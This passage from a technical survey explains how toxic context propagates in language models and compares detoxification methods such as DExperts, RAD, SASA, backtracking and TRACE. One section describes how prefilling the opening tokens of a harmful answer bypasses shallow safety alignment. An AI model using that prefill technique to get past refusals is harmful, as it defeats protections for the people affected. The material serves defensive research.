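
If every prompt in a set carried the same risk, these toxic rates over 25 continuations would mean that each continuation had about a 0.8% chance of being toxic on the non-toxic prompts and a 13.6% chance on the challenging ones. If the risk varies between prompts, the average chance must be higher. Part of the gap between the two sets also comes from how Gehman and colleagues selected the challenging prompts.

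According to *Leashing the Inner Demons* (2022), toxic tokens are mostly in the improbable tail of GPT-2's next-token distribution after a normal prompt, but among the most probable tokens after a toxic one. Nucleus sampling, which cuts off the tail, should therefore reduce toxicity much more after a normal prompt.

The kind of toxicity in a prompt often carries over to the output as well. Zhang and colleagues read a selection of highly toxic outputs from newer open models and found that profane prompts tended to lead to profanity and sexual prompts to sexual content. They classed every output they read as dependent on its prompt. But they picked these outputs arbitrarily from those with toxicity scores of 0.7 or more, so their findings illustrate the pattern without measuring how common it is.

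In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) provide the best figures for real conversations. They collected 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had shared publicly. For each conversation, they averaged the toxicity of the user's turns and, separately, of the model's turns. Within each platform, the rank correlation between the two averages was between 0.45 and 0.66 on Detoxify's scores. OpenAI's moderation service gave almost the same range.

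The correlation doesn't show whether the user or the model turned toxic first, and a request to translate an abusive letter would raise both averages without any mirroring. Toxicity was also low overall. Detoxify flagged 1.6% of the models' turns and 4.1% of the users', even though Yan and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1, which flags more text than the usual 0.5. People also choose which conversations to share, and may leave out the most toxic ones.

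*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) tested three assistants with a simulated user who pursued a harmful goal either in one message or over several turns, basing each new message on the assistant's previous replies. All three assistants had much higher harm scores in the multi-turn version. The scores measure harmful help rather than rude language. The simulated user also kept pushing for that help throughout, so the assistants' own earlier text can explain only part of the increase.

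### How risk adds up over a long text

Let $p_t$ be the probability that token $t$ is toxic, given that no earlier generated token was. The probability of at least one toxic token in a continuation of $T$ tokens is

$$1 - \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - p_t)$$

If the risk of toxicity is 1% at every step, whatever came before, the chance of at least one toxic token in a 20-token continuation is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. The chance passes 50% at 69 tokens and exceeds 99% at 500. A model that looks fairly safe on the standard 20-token test could therefore be almost certain to produce something toxic in a long answer, such as the 1,000-token continuations in *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations*.

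Real steps depend on each other, which changes these figures in more than one way. Some contexts carry far more risk than others. Suppose half of all prompts carry no risk and the other half carry a 2% risk per step. The average is still 1%, and the chance of a toxic token within 20 tokens is 17%, close to the earlier figure. Over 500 tokens, the chance is only 50%, because the risk-free prompts never lead to a toxic token.

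The risk of toxicity also changes within a single text. A harmless phrase such as "he grabbed her" can raise it, and a change of subject can lower it. In an example from Ko and colleagues, a prompt insults someone and ends with "I wish you". The token "die" then has a 3% chance of coming next, not counting other insults the model could produce.

When one toxic token makes later ones more likely, it increases the amount of toxic text that follows, but not the chance that the text contains any toxic token, which depends only on the steps before the first one. In an invented example, a 500-token text with a constant 1% risk at each token contains five toxic tokens on average. If the risk jumps to 20% after the first toxic token and stays there, the average is about 81. The early steps therefore matter a lot, because a method that prevents the first toxic token also prevents most of those that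 would have followed.

### Toxification reversal

*Self-Detoxifying Language Models via Toxification Reversal* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) shows how to measure what attention brings from a toxic context into the current state and subtract it. The method needs no training or second model. It relies on the fact that a negative prefix, such as "The following text is harmful:", makes a model write more toxic text.

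For each new token, the model first processes two copies of the context. One copy begins with a negative prefix and the other with a positive prefix announcing polite text. Everything after the prefix is identical, so differences at the newest position come from the prefixes. For head $h$ in layer $\ell$, let $o_{\ell,h}$ be the head's output at that position. The toxification direction is

$$\Delta_{\ell,h} = o^{-}_{\ell,h} - o^{+}_{\ell,h}$$

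with the minus sign marking the copy with the negative prefix. The model then processes the plain context, without any prefix, and subtracts this direction in every head:

$$o^{\text{new}}_{\ell,h} = o_{\ell,h} - \lambda_{\text{norm}}^{0.4}\, \lambda_{\text{sim}}^{0.6}\, \Delta_{\ell,h}$$

Two factors strengthen the correction in the heads that seem to matter most. The first, $\lambda_{\text{norm}} = 1 + \lVert \Delta_{\ell,h} \rVert$, is larger where the two prefixes produce very different outputs. The second, $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$, is 1 plus the cosine similarity between the head's current output and its output at the last token of the negative prefix, with negative similarities counted as zero. The method then rescales each layer's outputs to their original total length, so that the next computation receives vectors of a normal size.

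Leong and colleagues applied the edit only to the newest position because they expected changes to earlier positions to pull the continuation away from the prompt. The toxic words and their cache entries therefore remain, and the model has to repeat the correction at every step.

Leong and colleagues traced where toxicity arrives in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They gave it the prompt "Put your hand in my face and I'm going to" and used the logit lens to track the combined probability of 14 violent or offensive verbs through the layers. Without the correction, this probability climbed to nearly 100% at layer 24 and was still above 20% at the output. With the correction, it stayed below 1% throughout and fell almost to zero from about layer 16. Across many prompts, leaving out the correction had a large effect in the higher layers but little in the lower 16.

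On *RealToxicityPrompts*, toxification reversal reduced GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability from 38.2% to 17.5% for non-toxic prompts and from 84.2% to 62.5% for toxic ones. Perplexity rose by about two points in both cases. Leong and colleagues scored the texts with their own classifier, so these percentages aren't comparable with Perspective's. DExperts, which uses two additional models to adjust the next-token probabilities, scored lower, at 10.0% and 42.2%. Three graduate students compared 50 pairs of outputs and slightly preferred toxification reversal on toxicity, but they judged most pairs a tie and agreed with one another only moderately.

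Toxification reversal is weakest where the context is most toxic. On the challenging prompts, Ko and colleagues found that GPT-2 Large still had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.77 with toxification reversal, and its perplexity was three times that of their own method. One likely reason is that the direction comes from an artificial prefix. It captures what the model associates with words such as "harmful", which may differ from what an actual abusive paragraph adds to the hidden state. Leong and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss toxic ideas with no link to the prefix. *Fine-Grained Detoxification via Instance-Level Prefixes for Large Language Models* (2024) tries to cover more kinds of toxicity by comparing one positive prefix with several negative ones, each meant to bring out a different kind.

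### Cleaning the context first

Another option is to remove the toxicity from the context before the model continues it. In *CMD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) first tested whether this would help by using Perspective to find the toxic segments of a prompt and replacing them with a placeholder, starting with the worst. More toxic prompts had led to more toxic continuations, but after the replacement, toxicity dropped sharply and the continuations read better. This is stronger evidence than the correlations in real conversations, because Tang and colleagues changed the context themselves and kept the model the same. It doesn't separate the two channels, since changing the words also changes the cache.

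Models could not clean toxic text without help. When Tang and colleagues showed them a few examples and asked them to identify the toxic segments, GPT-2 XL found 3.8%, Llama-2-7B 12.5% and Mistral-7B-Instruct 13.1%. When asked to rewrite toxic text, the models left most of it unchanged.

CMD, short for context-aware model self-detoxification, therefore trains the model on worked examples of the whole procedure. Building an example takes several steps:

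- A small classifier scores short segments of the prompt and marks the toxic ones.
- A second model fills the marked gaps with harmless wording of similar meaning.
- The language model writes several continuations of the cleaned prompt, and Perspective picks the least toxic.
- A template joins the steps into one text, from the toxic segments through the cleaned prompt to the continuation.

Training on these texts teaches the model to go through all the steps by itself. Because a clean prompt can still lead to a toxic continuation, Tang and colleagues added a contrastive loss. For the representation $z$ of the model's output, the least toxic candidate $z_{+}$ and all candidates $z_j$, the loss is

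$$-\log \frac{\exp(\cos(z, z_{+}))}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(z, z_j))}$$

It falls as the output becomes more similar to the best candidate than to the toxic ones. The table gives toxicity probabilities before and after training.

| Model | Toxic prompts, before | Toxic prompts, after | Non-toxic prompts, before | Non-toxic prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 80.5% | 17.0% | 25.6% | 4.2% |
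| Flan-T5-XL | 93.0% | 9.0% | 24.0% | 3.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 74.5% | 9.5% | 20.9% | 3.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 79.0% | 6.0% | 24.3% | 4.1% |
| Llama-2-13B | 84.5% | 7.5% | 24.7% | 4.6% |

In the larger models, the training almost closed the gap in output toxicity between toxic and non-toxic prompts. The model writes the cleaned version after the original prompt, so the original words and their cache entries remain available to attention, but the training evidently taught the model to follow the cleaned version instead. A toxic context therefore makes toxic output likely but not inevitable.

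These results call for caution because Perspective was used both to select the continuations for the training examples and to score the results, so the model may have partly learned what Perspective misses. Some of the comparisons with other methods are also unreliable. For GeDi, which changes next-token probabilities, Tang and colleagues report an expected maximum toxicity of 0.64 on toxic prompts and a toxicity probability of 3.5%. These figures are inconsistent, because if only 3.5% of prompts have a maximum above 0.5, the average maximum can't exceed about 0.52.

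### Polite replies that endorse an insult

Cleaning the context suits a model that is completing a passage, but in a conversation the model has to respond to the other person's offensive words. It can answer a racist remark with "I completely agree", which contains no offensive word and would get a low toxicity score on its own. Qian and Yan (2023), in *Language Model Detoxification in Dialogue with Contextualized Stance Control*, set out to prevent such replies.

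Agreement is only a problem if the other person has said something offensive. With $t_c = 1$ for an offensive remark and $s_r = 1$ for a reply that supports it, there are four cases:

| | Reply does not support the remark ($s_r = 0$) | Reply supports the remark ($s_r = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless remark ($t_c = 0$) | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Offensive remark ($t_c = 1$) | Acceptable | Not acceptable |

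A fixed instruction to disagree would spoil ordinary conversation. A separate classifier could decide when to apply it, but the classifier's mistakes would affect the replies. Qian and Yan instead trained short sequences of vectors that go in front of the conversation, and left the language model unchanged. One sequence, the meta prefix, makes the model read the remark it is answering and produce a second sequence suited to that remark. The method adds this second sequence to one that discourages toxic wording, and the sum guides the reply.

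To make the result depend on the remark, they trained one meta prefix for the acceptable cases and one for the unacceptable case. For offensive remarks, a loss term pushes the outputs of the two apart:

$$L_s = \max(m - d_s,\, 0)^2$$

Here $d_s$ is the distance between the two outputs for the same remark, and $m = 0.8$ is the distance they should reach. Another term of the same form separates the acceptable prefix's average output for offensive remarks from its average output for harmless ones. After training, the method uses only the acceptable prefix.

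Qian and Yan tested the method on DialoGPT, a 345-million-parameter model trained on Reddit conversations. With it, the model supported offensive remarks less often than with the other methods they tried, and toxic wording stayed rare. The method also interfered less with replies to harmless remarks. Qian and Yan had dropped neutral replies from the prefixes' training data because including them confused the models, although a neutral reply is often the natural response to an offensive remark.

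### The first few tokens of a response

Context can carry safe behaviour forward too. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training. GPT-4 judged 68.6% of its answers harmful. When they made the model begin each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share fell to 2.1%. The model had learned from ordinary writing that text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one.

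Safety training can exploit the same pattern. If it makes refusals likely at the start of an answer, it hardly needs to change anything later. To test whether this happens, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers and compared the next-token probabilities of a safety-trained model, $\pi_{\text{safe}}$, with those of its base version, $\pi_{\text{base}}$, at each position $t$:

$$D_t = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{safe}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{safe}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

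This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero where the two models make identical predictions. In both the Llama and Gemma families, it was high for the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much lower after that, so the safety-trained model went on to predict nearly the same words as the one without safety training.

An attacker who can write the start of a model's answer can bypass most of its protection. As Qi and colleagues supplied more tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%. They measured compliance with dangerous requests, not toxicity, but the same weakness would affect an answer that turns abusive halfway through.

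Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training examples, whose human writers don't start a harmful reply and then refuse. Reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises the model's own answers, doesn't provide this practice either, because a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover. They propose adding examples that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal.

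Changing the training schedule can also extend the effect. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged version of DPO suppressed unsafe tokens more strongly than standard DPO at almost every position. Average suppression between positions 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 with standard DPO to 9.0 with the staged version.

Partway through a harmful answer, the model may already have the information it needs to stop. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that signs of harm in the model's hidden states become clearer as the answer grows. These signs are hard to read at the answer's own tokens, but they show up clearly when the researchers insert, mid-answer, the markers that normally open the assistant's turn.

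### Going back after a bad start

A system can delete unsafe text rather than rely on the model to recover mid-sentence. *CARE* (2025) holds the latest tokens in a buffer before the user sees them. If a separate guard model finds them unsafe, the system empties the buffer and samples again from the last safe point, up to a fixed number of times. This clears both channels. Keys and values don't depend on later tokens, so cutting the cache at the same point restores it exactly.

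But every new attempt starts from the same context and draws from the same probabilities. Five attempts will almost never all be unsafe if each has a 10% chance of being unsafe, but they will all be unsafe 59% of the time if a hostile prompt raises that chance to 90%. *CARE* itself describes plain resampling as having limited effectiveness.

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained the model to notice the problem on its own. They added a special reset token to the vocabulary. When the model produces it, the system discards everything written before it and shows the user only what follows. The first stage of training takes a request $x$, an unsafe answer $y^{-}$ and a safe answer $y^{+}$, and raises

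$$\log p(\text{reset},\, y^{+} \mid x,\, \text{start of } y^{-})$$

The unsafe opening appears only as context, so the model doesn't learn to write it. A second stage uses DPO with two kinds of preference pair. In the first, the preferred response is an unsafe opening followed by a reset and a safe answer, and the rejected response is the full unsafe answer. In the second, the preferred response is a safe answer, and the rejected response starts safely but breaks off, resets and turns unsafe, which discourages needless resets.

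The test used 1,033 harmful requests, and another model judged the answers. Resets lowered the share of unsafe answers from 5.2% to 1.5% for Llama-3-8B and from 10.8% to 6.1% for Gemma-2-2B, compared with models that had the same training but no resets. The first stage alone had little effect because the models hardly ever used the reset token. After DPO, they used it on about half of the requests or more, which suggests many false alarms. On these requests, resets delayed the first useful word by about a second and reduced throughput by 12%. Lowering the reset token's logit slightly removed most of the delay and throughput loss, with little loss of safety.

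The unsafe opening stays in the context and the cache while the model writes its second answer, but Zhang, Chi and colleagues found that the text after a reset was almost always safe. As with CMD, training changed how the model responds to toxic context without removing it.

Discarding the whole answer makes sense when the request itself is harmful, but is wasteful when one offensive comment appears in several pages of good code. *Backtracking for Safety* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to motivate BSAFE, a more selective method. The model writes a backtrack token, copies the offending passage, writes a replacement and continues. The token can also indicate the type of violation, so a developer can adjust one logit to make corrections for racism, for example, more or less frequent.

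BSAFE was tested on 100 prewritten partial answers that began helpfully and then turned toxic. Ordinary instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families continued 52% to 69% of them unsafely, compared with 6% to 9% for the BSAFE models. The test examples closely resembled the training data, but the method did about as well on a separate set of harmful requests. Copying the unsafe passage still takes time. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) avoids this by having the model output the type of violation and the number of tokens to go back.

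## How do methods that change the next-token probabilities work?

A decoding-time method changes the next-token probabilities before each token is sampled, without changing the model's weights. By contrast, a system that deletes an unsafe passage and samples again uses the same probabilities as before. Most decoding-time methods add a number to each token's logit, and they differ mainly in how they compute that number. Adding $a$ to a logit multiplies the token's probability by $e^{a}$, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

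### Gradients, Bayes' rule and expert models

PPLM (plug-and-play language model), an early method, takes an indirect route. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, attached a small attribute classifier to GPT-2 Medium. At every step, PPLM calculates how a small change to each number in the key-value cache would affect the classifier's prediction, and shifts the cache $H$ toward the wanted attribute $a$:

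$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H + \eta\, \frac{\nabla \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H)}{\lVert \nabla \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H) \rVert^{\gamma}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the method normalises the gradient. After 3 to 10 such updates, the model computes new logits from the shifted cache. Without a constraint, the updates soon lead to nonsense that scores well on the classifier. PPLM therefore penalises predictions that diverge from the original ones, and draws the token from a weighted geometric mean of the new and old probabilities.

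Each PPLM update needs a backward pass through the whole language model. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) reports that PPLM takes 40 times as long to run as the unmodified model.

GeDi, short for generative discriminator, replaces the gradients with Bayes' rule. It uses a second, smaller language model that predicts the next token given a label, such as toxic or non-toxic. For a label $c$ and a candidate token $v$,

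$$P(c \mid x_{<t}, v) = \frac{P(c)\, P(x_{<t}, v \mid c)}{\sum_{c'} P(c')\, P(x_{<t}, v \mid c')}$$

Suppose the two labels are equally likely so far, and $v$ has a probability of 0.02 under the toxic label and 0.005 under the non-toxic one. The text ending in $v$ then has an 80% chance of being toxic. Running the small model once per label gives these probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, whereas an ordinary classifier would have to process each candidate token separately. Models that learn only to predict text tend to be weaker classifiers, so *GeDi* (2020) adds a classification loss to the usual training.

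DExperts compares two language models directly. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, the anti-expert, on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic. They fine-tuned another, the expert, on about 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked. At each step, all three models process the same context, and DExperts draws from

$$\text{softmax}\big(z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})\big)$$

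where $z$, $z^{+}$ and $z^{-}$ are the logits of the main model, the expert and the anti-expert. Both fine-tuned models have learned to write like online commenters. Subtracting one from the other largely cancels that shared style and leaves the difference in toxicity.

To see the effect of one step, suppose the first token in the three-token vocabulary from the first worked example is toxic and $\alpha = 2$, the setting Liu and colleagues chose.

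| | Token 1 (toxic) | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original logit | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Original probability | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Expert minus anti-expert | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| New logit | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| New probability | 0.042 | 0.844 | 0.114 |

The toxic token goes from the most probable to the least probable. Token 3's logit stays the same, but its probability rises slightly because the other two logits have changed.

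Before combining the logits, DExperts discards every token outside the main model's nucleus. Otherwise a large difference between the two experts could promote a word that makes no sense in the context. But if one token already has more than 90% of the probability, it is the only candidate left at the usual nucleus setting of 0.9, so the model will choose it whatever the value of $\alpha$.

Liu and colleagues compared the three methods on GPT-2 Large with 10,000 non-toxic prompts, but tested PPLM on only 1,000 of them because it requires so much computation.

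| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.6 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.0 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.0 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.4 |

PPLM hardly reduced toxicity. GeDi reduced it substantially but more than doubled perplexity. DExperts without the expert, which contrasts the anti-expert with the main model, also damaged fluency, as one would expect if the comment style no longer cancels out. Generating text from the non-toxic expert alone gave a toxicity probability of 0.464, so most of the benefit comes from the anti-expert.

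DExperts needs access only to the main model's output. Liu and colleagues applied it to GPT-3 Ada through an interface that showed only the 100 most probable tokens, and toxicity probability fell from 0.515 to 0.111. It also works with little data, since experts trained for about three minutes on roughly 650 toxic comments reduced toxicity to about GeDi's level. Human raters saw a smaller difference, judging DExperts less toxic than plain GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse. The raters compared randomly chosen continuations, many of them harmless under either method, while the automatic measures depend on the most toxic of 25 continuations.

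### Scoring each candidate with a reward model

Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, replaced the two experts with one model that scores text. Their method, RAD, takes the main model's $k$ most probable tokens, appends each of them in turn to the text so far, and computes a reward $\rho$ between 0 and 1 for each result, with higher rewards for less toxic text. It then draws from

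$$\text{softmax}(z + \beta \rho)$$

over those $k$ tokens. With $\beta = 50$, a candidate whose reward is 0.1 higher than another's gains a factor of $e^{5}$, or about 148, relative to it.

The reward model is a GPT-2 Small that Deng and Raffel fine-tuned on two million comments with toxicity labels. It has to score unfinished text, so they trained it on every prefix of each comment. For a comment of $l$ tokens with the correct reward $\hat r$, the loss is

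$$L = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{l} t\,(r_t - \hat r)^2}{l(l+1)/2}$$

where $r_t$ is the prediction after $t$ tokens. Every prefix has the whole comment's label as its target, so the model learns to anticipate toxicity from an opening. Longer prefixes, which contain more evidence, count for more.

Processing the whole text again for every candidate would take a lot of computation. RAD's reward model avoids this by keeping a key-value cache, as the generator does, so it computes only one new position per candidate. Deng and Raffel still estimate that RAD with $k = 20$ multiplies the computation per token by 3.4 for GPT-2 Large. For LLaMA 65B the factor is only 1.03, because the same reward model is tiny by comparison. Their estimates for DExperts are similar, at 3.0 and 1.02.

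With $k = 20$ and $\beta = 100$, RAD lowered GPT-2 Large's expected maximum toxicity from 0.384 to 0.148 and its toxicity probability from 0.257 to 0.005, while perplexity rose from 11.3 to 13.7. At $\beta = 300$, expected maximum toxicity fell to 0.099, but perplexity reached 20 and the text became more repetitive. Deng and Raffel also rescored the output of DExperts with the same version of Perspective and found an expected maximum toxicity of 0.201. Their fluency comparison is less reliable because the perplexity they list for DExperts, 32.4, comes from Liu and colleagues' test, in which the unmodified model scored 25.5 rather than 11.3.

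RAD was less effective on LLaMA. At $\beta = 100$, the 65B model's expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.337 to 0.232, and results for the three smaller versions were similar. Deng and Raffel suspect that this is because LLaMA and the GPT-2 reward model split text differently. A candidate LLaMA token may end in the middle of a GPT-2 token, which would distort its reward. They recommend using a reward model from the same family as the main model.

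### Using the model's own embedding

SASA (self-disciplined autoregressive sampling), by Ko and colleagues, classifies text using the language model's final hidden state for the last token, so it needs no second model.

Ko and colleagues ran about two million labelled comments through the model and saved the embedding of each one's last token. They counted a comment as toxic if its label was above zero, however slightly, which gave about 1.4 million non-toxic comments and 600,000 toxic ones. They then assumed that the embeddings of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with different means but the same spread. If $\mu_1$ is the non-toxic mean, $\mu_2$ the toxic mean and $\Sigma$ the shared covariance matrix, the classifier has a closed form:

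$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\,\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{\mu_1 + \mu_2}{2}$$

An embedding $g$ counts as non-toxic if $w \cdot (g - b) > 0$, where $b$ is the midpoint between the two class means. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions in which embeddings vary a lot within both classes. Computing the means and the covariance takes one pass over the data, with no iterative training.

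During generation, SASA appends each candidate token $v$ to the context and computes its margin, the signed distance from the boundary between the classes:

$$m(v) = \frac{w \cdot \big(g(x_{<t}, v) - b\big)}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

A positive margin means the text is on the non-toxic side. To limit computation, SASA computes margins only for the most probable candidates. A softmax over the margins then gives each candidate a score $\pi_m(v)$ between 0 and 1.

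SASA looks for new probabilities $p$ that favour high scores without moving far from the model's original probabilities $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It chooses the $p$ that maximises

$$\sum_v p(v)\,\pi_m(v) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score of the token drawn, and the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original probabilities. A larger $\beta$ makes departures from them cheaper. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $p(v)$ must equal the same constant, because the probabilities have to sum to one. This gives

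$$\log \frac{p(v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)} = \beta\,\pi_m(v) + \text{constant}$$

and therefore

$$p = \text{softmax}(z + \beta\,\pi_m)$$

RAD uses the same formula with rewards in place of $\pi_m$, so the derivation justifies it too. Reinforcement learning from a reward model has the same kind of objective but changes the model's weights to optimize it, whereas SASA solves it separately for each token. The solution is optimal only for one step and the given margins, so the margins may still measure toxicity incorrectly, and a series of optimal steps may not produce the least toxic text.

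For the insulting prompt that ends with "I wish you", "die" has the most negative margin of all the candidates, and SASA lowers its probability from 0.03 to 0.003. SASA raises the logits of the alternatives more than the logit of "die", so the probability of "die" falls after the softmax. The logit of "die" itself doesn't fall, because $\pi_m$ is never negative.

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so SASA and RAD have no effect when all the candidate tokens look equally toxic.

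### RAD and SASA at the same fluency

The table compares the two methods using the informative settings from Ko and colleagues' tests that were closest in perplexity. It gives expected maximum toxicity, followed by perplexity in brackets. Perplexities are comparable only within a row.

| Model and prompts | Unmodified toxicity | RAD | SASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, non-toxic | 0.327 | 0.114 (10.05) | 0.191 (10.16) |
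| Llama-2-7B, non-toxic | 0.323 | 0.143 (6.41) | 0.188 (7.01) |
| GPT-2 Large, challenging | 0.883 | 0.383 (10.26) | 0.545 (11.47) |
| Llama-2-7B, challenging | 0.870 | 0.481 (7.33) | 0.426 (7.20) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, challenging | 0.727 | 0.408 (7.40) | 0.283 (7.39) |

RAD is better than SASA on non-toxic prompts for both models tested. On challenging prompts, SASA is better for the two Llama models, but RAD is clearly better for GPT-2 Large. SASA may do better on the Llama models because a newer model's embeddings separate toxic from non-toxic text more cleanly, as Ko and colleagues suggest for the instruction-tuned Llama. The mismatch between tokenizers may also make RAD less effective on Llama.

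SASA can reach lower toxicity than RAD if a developer accepts higher perplexity. On non-toxic prompts, SASA's lowest toxicity score for GPT-2 Large was 0.083, at a perplexity of 12.1. At its strongest setting on the instruction-tuned Llama, it reduced expected maximum toxicity on challenging prompts from 0.727 to 0.234, and toxicity probability from 0.892 to 0.171.

Generating the test texts with GPT-2 Large took 2.1 hours without any detoxification method, 2.9 hours with SASA and 5.5 hours with RAD. For Llama-2-7B, the times were 2.9, 3.1 and 5.6 hours. However, Ko and colleagues measured these times without reusing earlier computations, and RAD's design depends on that reuse, so the figures probably exaggerate SASA's speed advantage.

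Most of the toxic language that SASA failed to remove was swearing. On Llama-2-7B's challenging prompts, Perspective's figure for identity attacks fell from 0.249 to 0.017 and its figure for threats from 0.308 to 0.024, but profanity fell only from 0.929 to 0.380. In one failure, the prompt ended with "don't give a" and the model supplied the usual swear word. After a stock phrase like this, there may be no other plausible next word.

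A word filter sets the probability of banned words to zero. When Ko and colleagues added a list of 403 banned words to SASA, expected maximum toxicity on the same prompts fell from 0.426 to 0.178, but perplexity rose from 7.2 to 19.7. When a banned word is the likely continuation, the filter forces the model to choose an unlikely one. It also doesn't block threats made of ordinary words, and it blocks banned words in quotations and other legitimate uses.

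### Estimating where a sentence is heading

A score for the text so far can miss a candidate that is harmless now but tends to lead to something toxic. Weng and colleagues start from the correct rule for generating text with a wanted attribute $s$, such as non-toxicity:

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, s) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; p(s \mid x_{\le t})$$

The second factor is the chance that the finished text will have the attribute, averaged over everything the model might write next:

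$$p(s \mid x_{\le t}) = \sum_{x_{>t}} p(s \mid x_{\le t}, x_{>t})\; p(x_{>t} \mid x_{\le t})$$

Suppose two candidate tokens are equally probable, but 30% of the first token's continuations are toxic, compared with only 5% of the second's. The second factor is then 0.70 for the first token and 0.95 for the second, and their probabilities become 0.42 and 0.58. The sum is difficult to compute because, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 19 tokens still to write, it has more than $10^{89}$ terms.

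RAD's reward model estimates this quantity indirectly, since it learns to predict a whole comment's label from its opening. But people wrote the comments it was trained on, and the language model may continue the same opening differently. Another option is to sample some continuations at every step, but this is slow and gives noisy estimates when toxicity is rare.

TRACE, the method of Weng and colleagues, computes the sum exactly for a much simpler model of the text, a hidden Markov model (HMM). An HMM is always in one of a fixed number of unobserved states. At each step it moves to a new state with probability $p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t)$ and produces a token with probability $p(x_{t+1} \mid z_{t+1})$. Given the current state, later states and tokens don't depend on earlier ones. Weng and colleagues trained an HMM once to imitate the language model, using ten million samples for Gemma-2B.

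TRACE also needs a classifier simple enough to fit into the calculation. It gives each vocabulary token a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and takes the product over the text as the probability that the text is non-toxic. If $B_t(z_t)$ is the expected product of the weights still to come, given the current state, it can be worked out backward from the end of the text:

$$B_t(z_t) = \sum_{z_{t+1}} p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t) \left[\sum_{x} p(x \mid z_{t+1})\, w(x)\right] B_{t+1}(z_{t+1})$$

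with $B = 1$ after the last token. These values don't depend on the prompt, so TRACE computes them once and stores them. During generation, it updates the probabilities of the HMM's states for each candidate token and averages the stored values accordingly. It multiplies the result by the weights of the tokens already written, and then by the language model's own probability.

For example, suppose an HMM has a calm state, where the average token weight is 0.99, and a hostile state, where it is 0.90, and never switches between them. With ten tokens left, the expected product of the weights is $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$ in the calm state and $0.90^{10} \approx 0.35$ in the hostile one. A candidate token that clearly indicates the calm state gets a factor of 0.90, and one that leaves both states equally likely gets 0.63. The second candidate loses nearly a third of its probability relative to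 the first, even if the token itself is harmless.

On non-toxic prompts, TRACE reduced GPT-2 Large's expected maximum toxicity from 0.385 to 0.187 and its toxicity probability from 0.254 to 0.026. An additional setting that sharpens the difference between good and bad continuations reduced them to 0.163 and 0.016. Perplexity rose from 25.6 to 29.8, and diversity hardly changed. Generation took only about 1.1 times as long as with the unmodified model. Controlling a new attribute requires only fitting new token weights, which takes about ten seconds.

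The classifier is TRACE's main weakness. It multiplies a separate weight for each word, so it can't represent toxicity that depends on how words combine, as it often does. Every word in "he grabbed her", for example, would have a weight close to 1, so the phrase would score as harmless. TRACE therefore mostly estimates how likely offensive words are to appear later. Weng and colleagues confirm that their classifier is less accurate than a neural one, but argue that the exact calculation makes up for it.

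Comparisons with other methods only partly support this. Weng and colleagues list DExperts at 0.314, but that figure comes from a test where GPT-2 Large itself scored 0.527. In Deng and Raffel's rescoring, which has almost the same baseline as TRACE's test, DExperts scored 0.201 and RAD scored 0.148 at $\beta = 100$. On toxicity alone, looking ahead has not clearly outperformed a well-trained score for the existing text. Its clearest advantage is that it needs little computation on small models.

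The HMM also captures context poorly. In an example from *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations*, replacing "coach" with "employee" in "they fired the coach after just one" hardly changes the HMM's predictions. The paper's method, LTLA (learning to look ahead), uses the language model to process the context instead. It passes the language model's hidden state through one learned layer to set the probabilities of the HMM's states, which the HMM then uses to predict the text that follows.

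LTLA limits computation in two ways. It uses the hidden state from before the candidate token and then advances the HMM by one step for all candidates at once, so the language model runs only once per generated token. It also keeps the same transition and token probabilities for all prompts, so the stored backward values remain valid. The number of states still limits how much information the HMM can carry from earlier tokens to later ones, so an HMM with 4,096 states can carry at most 12 bits.

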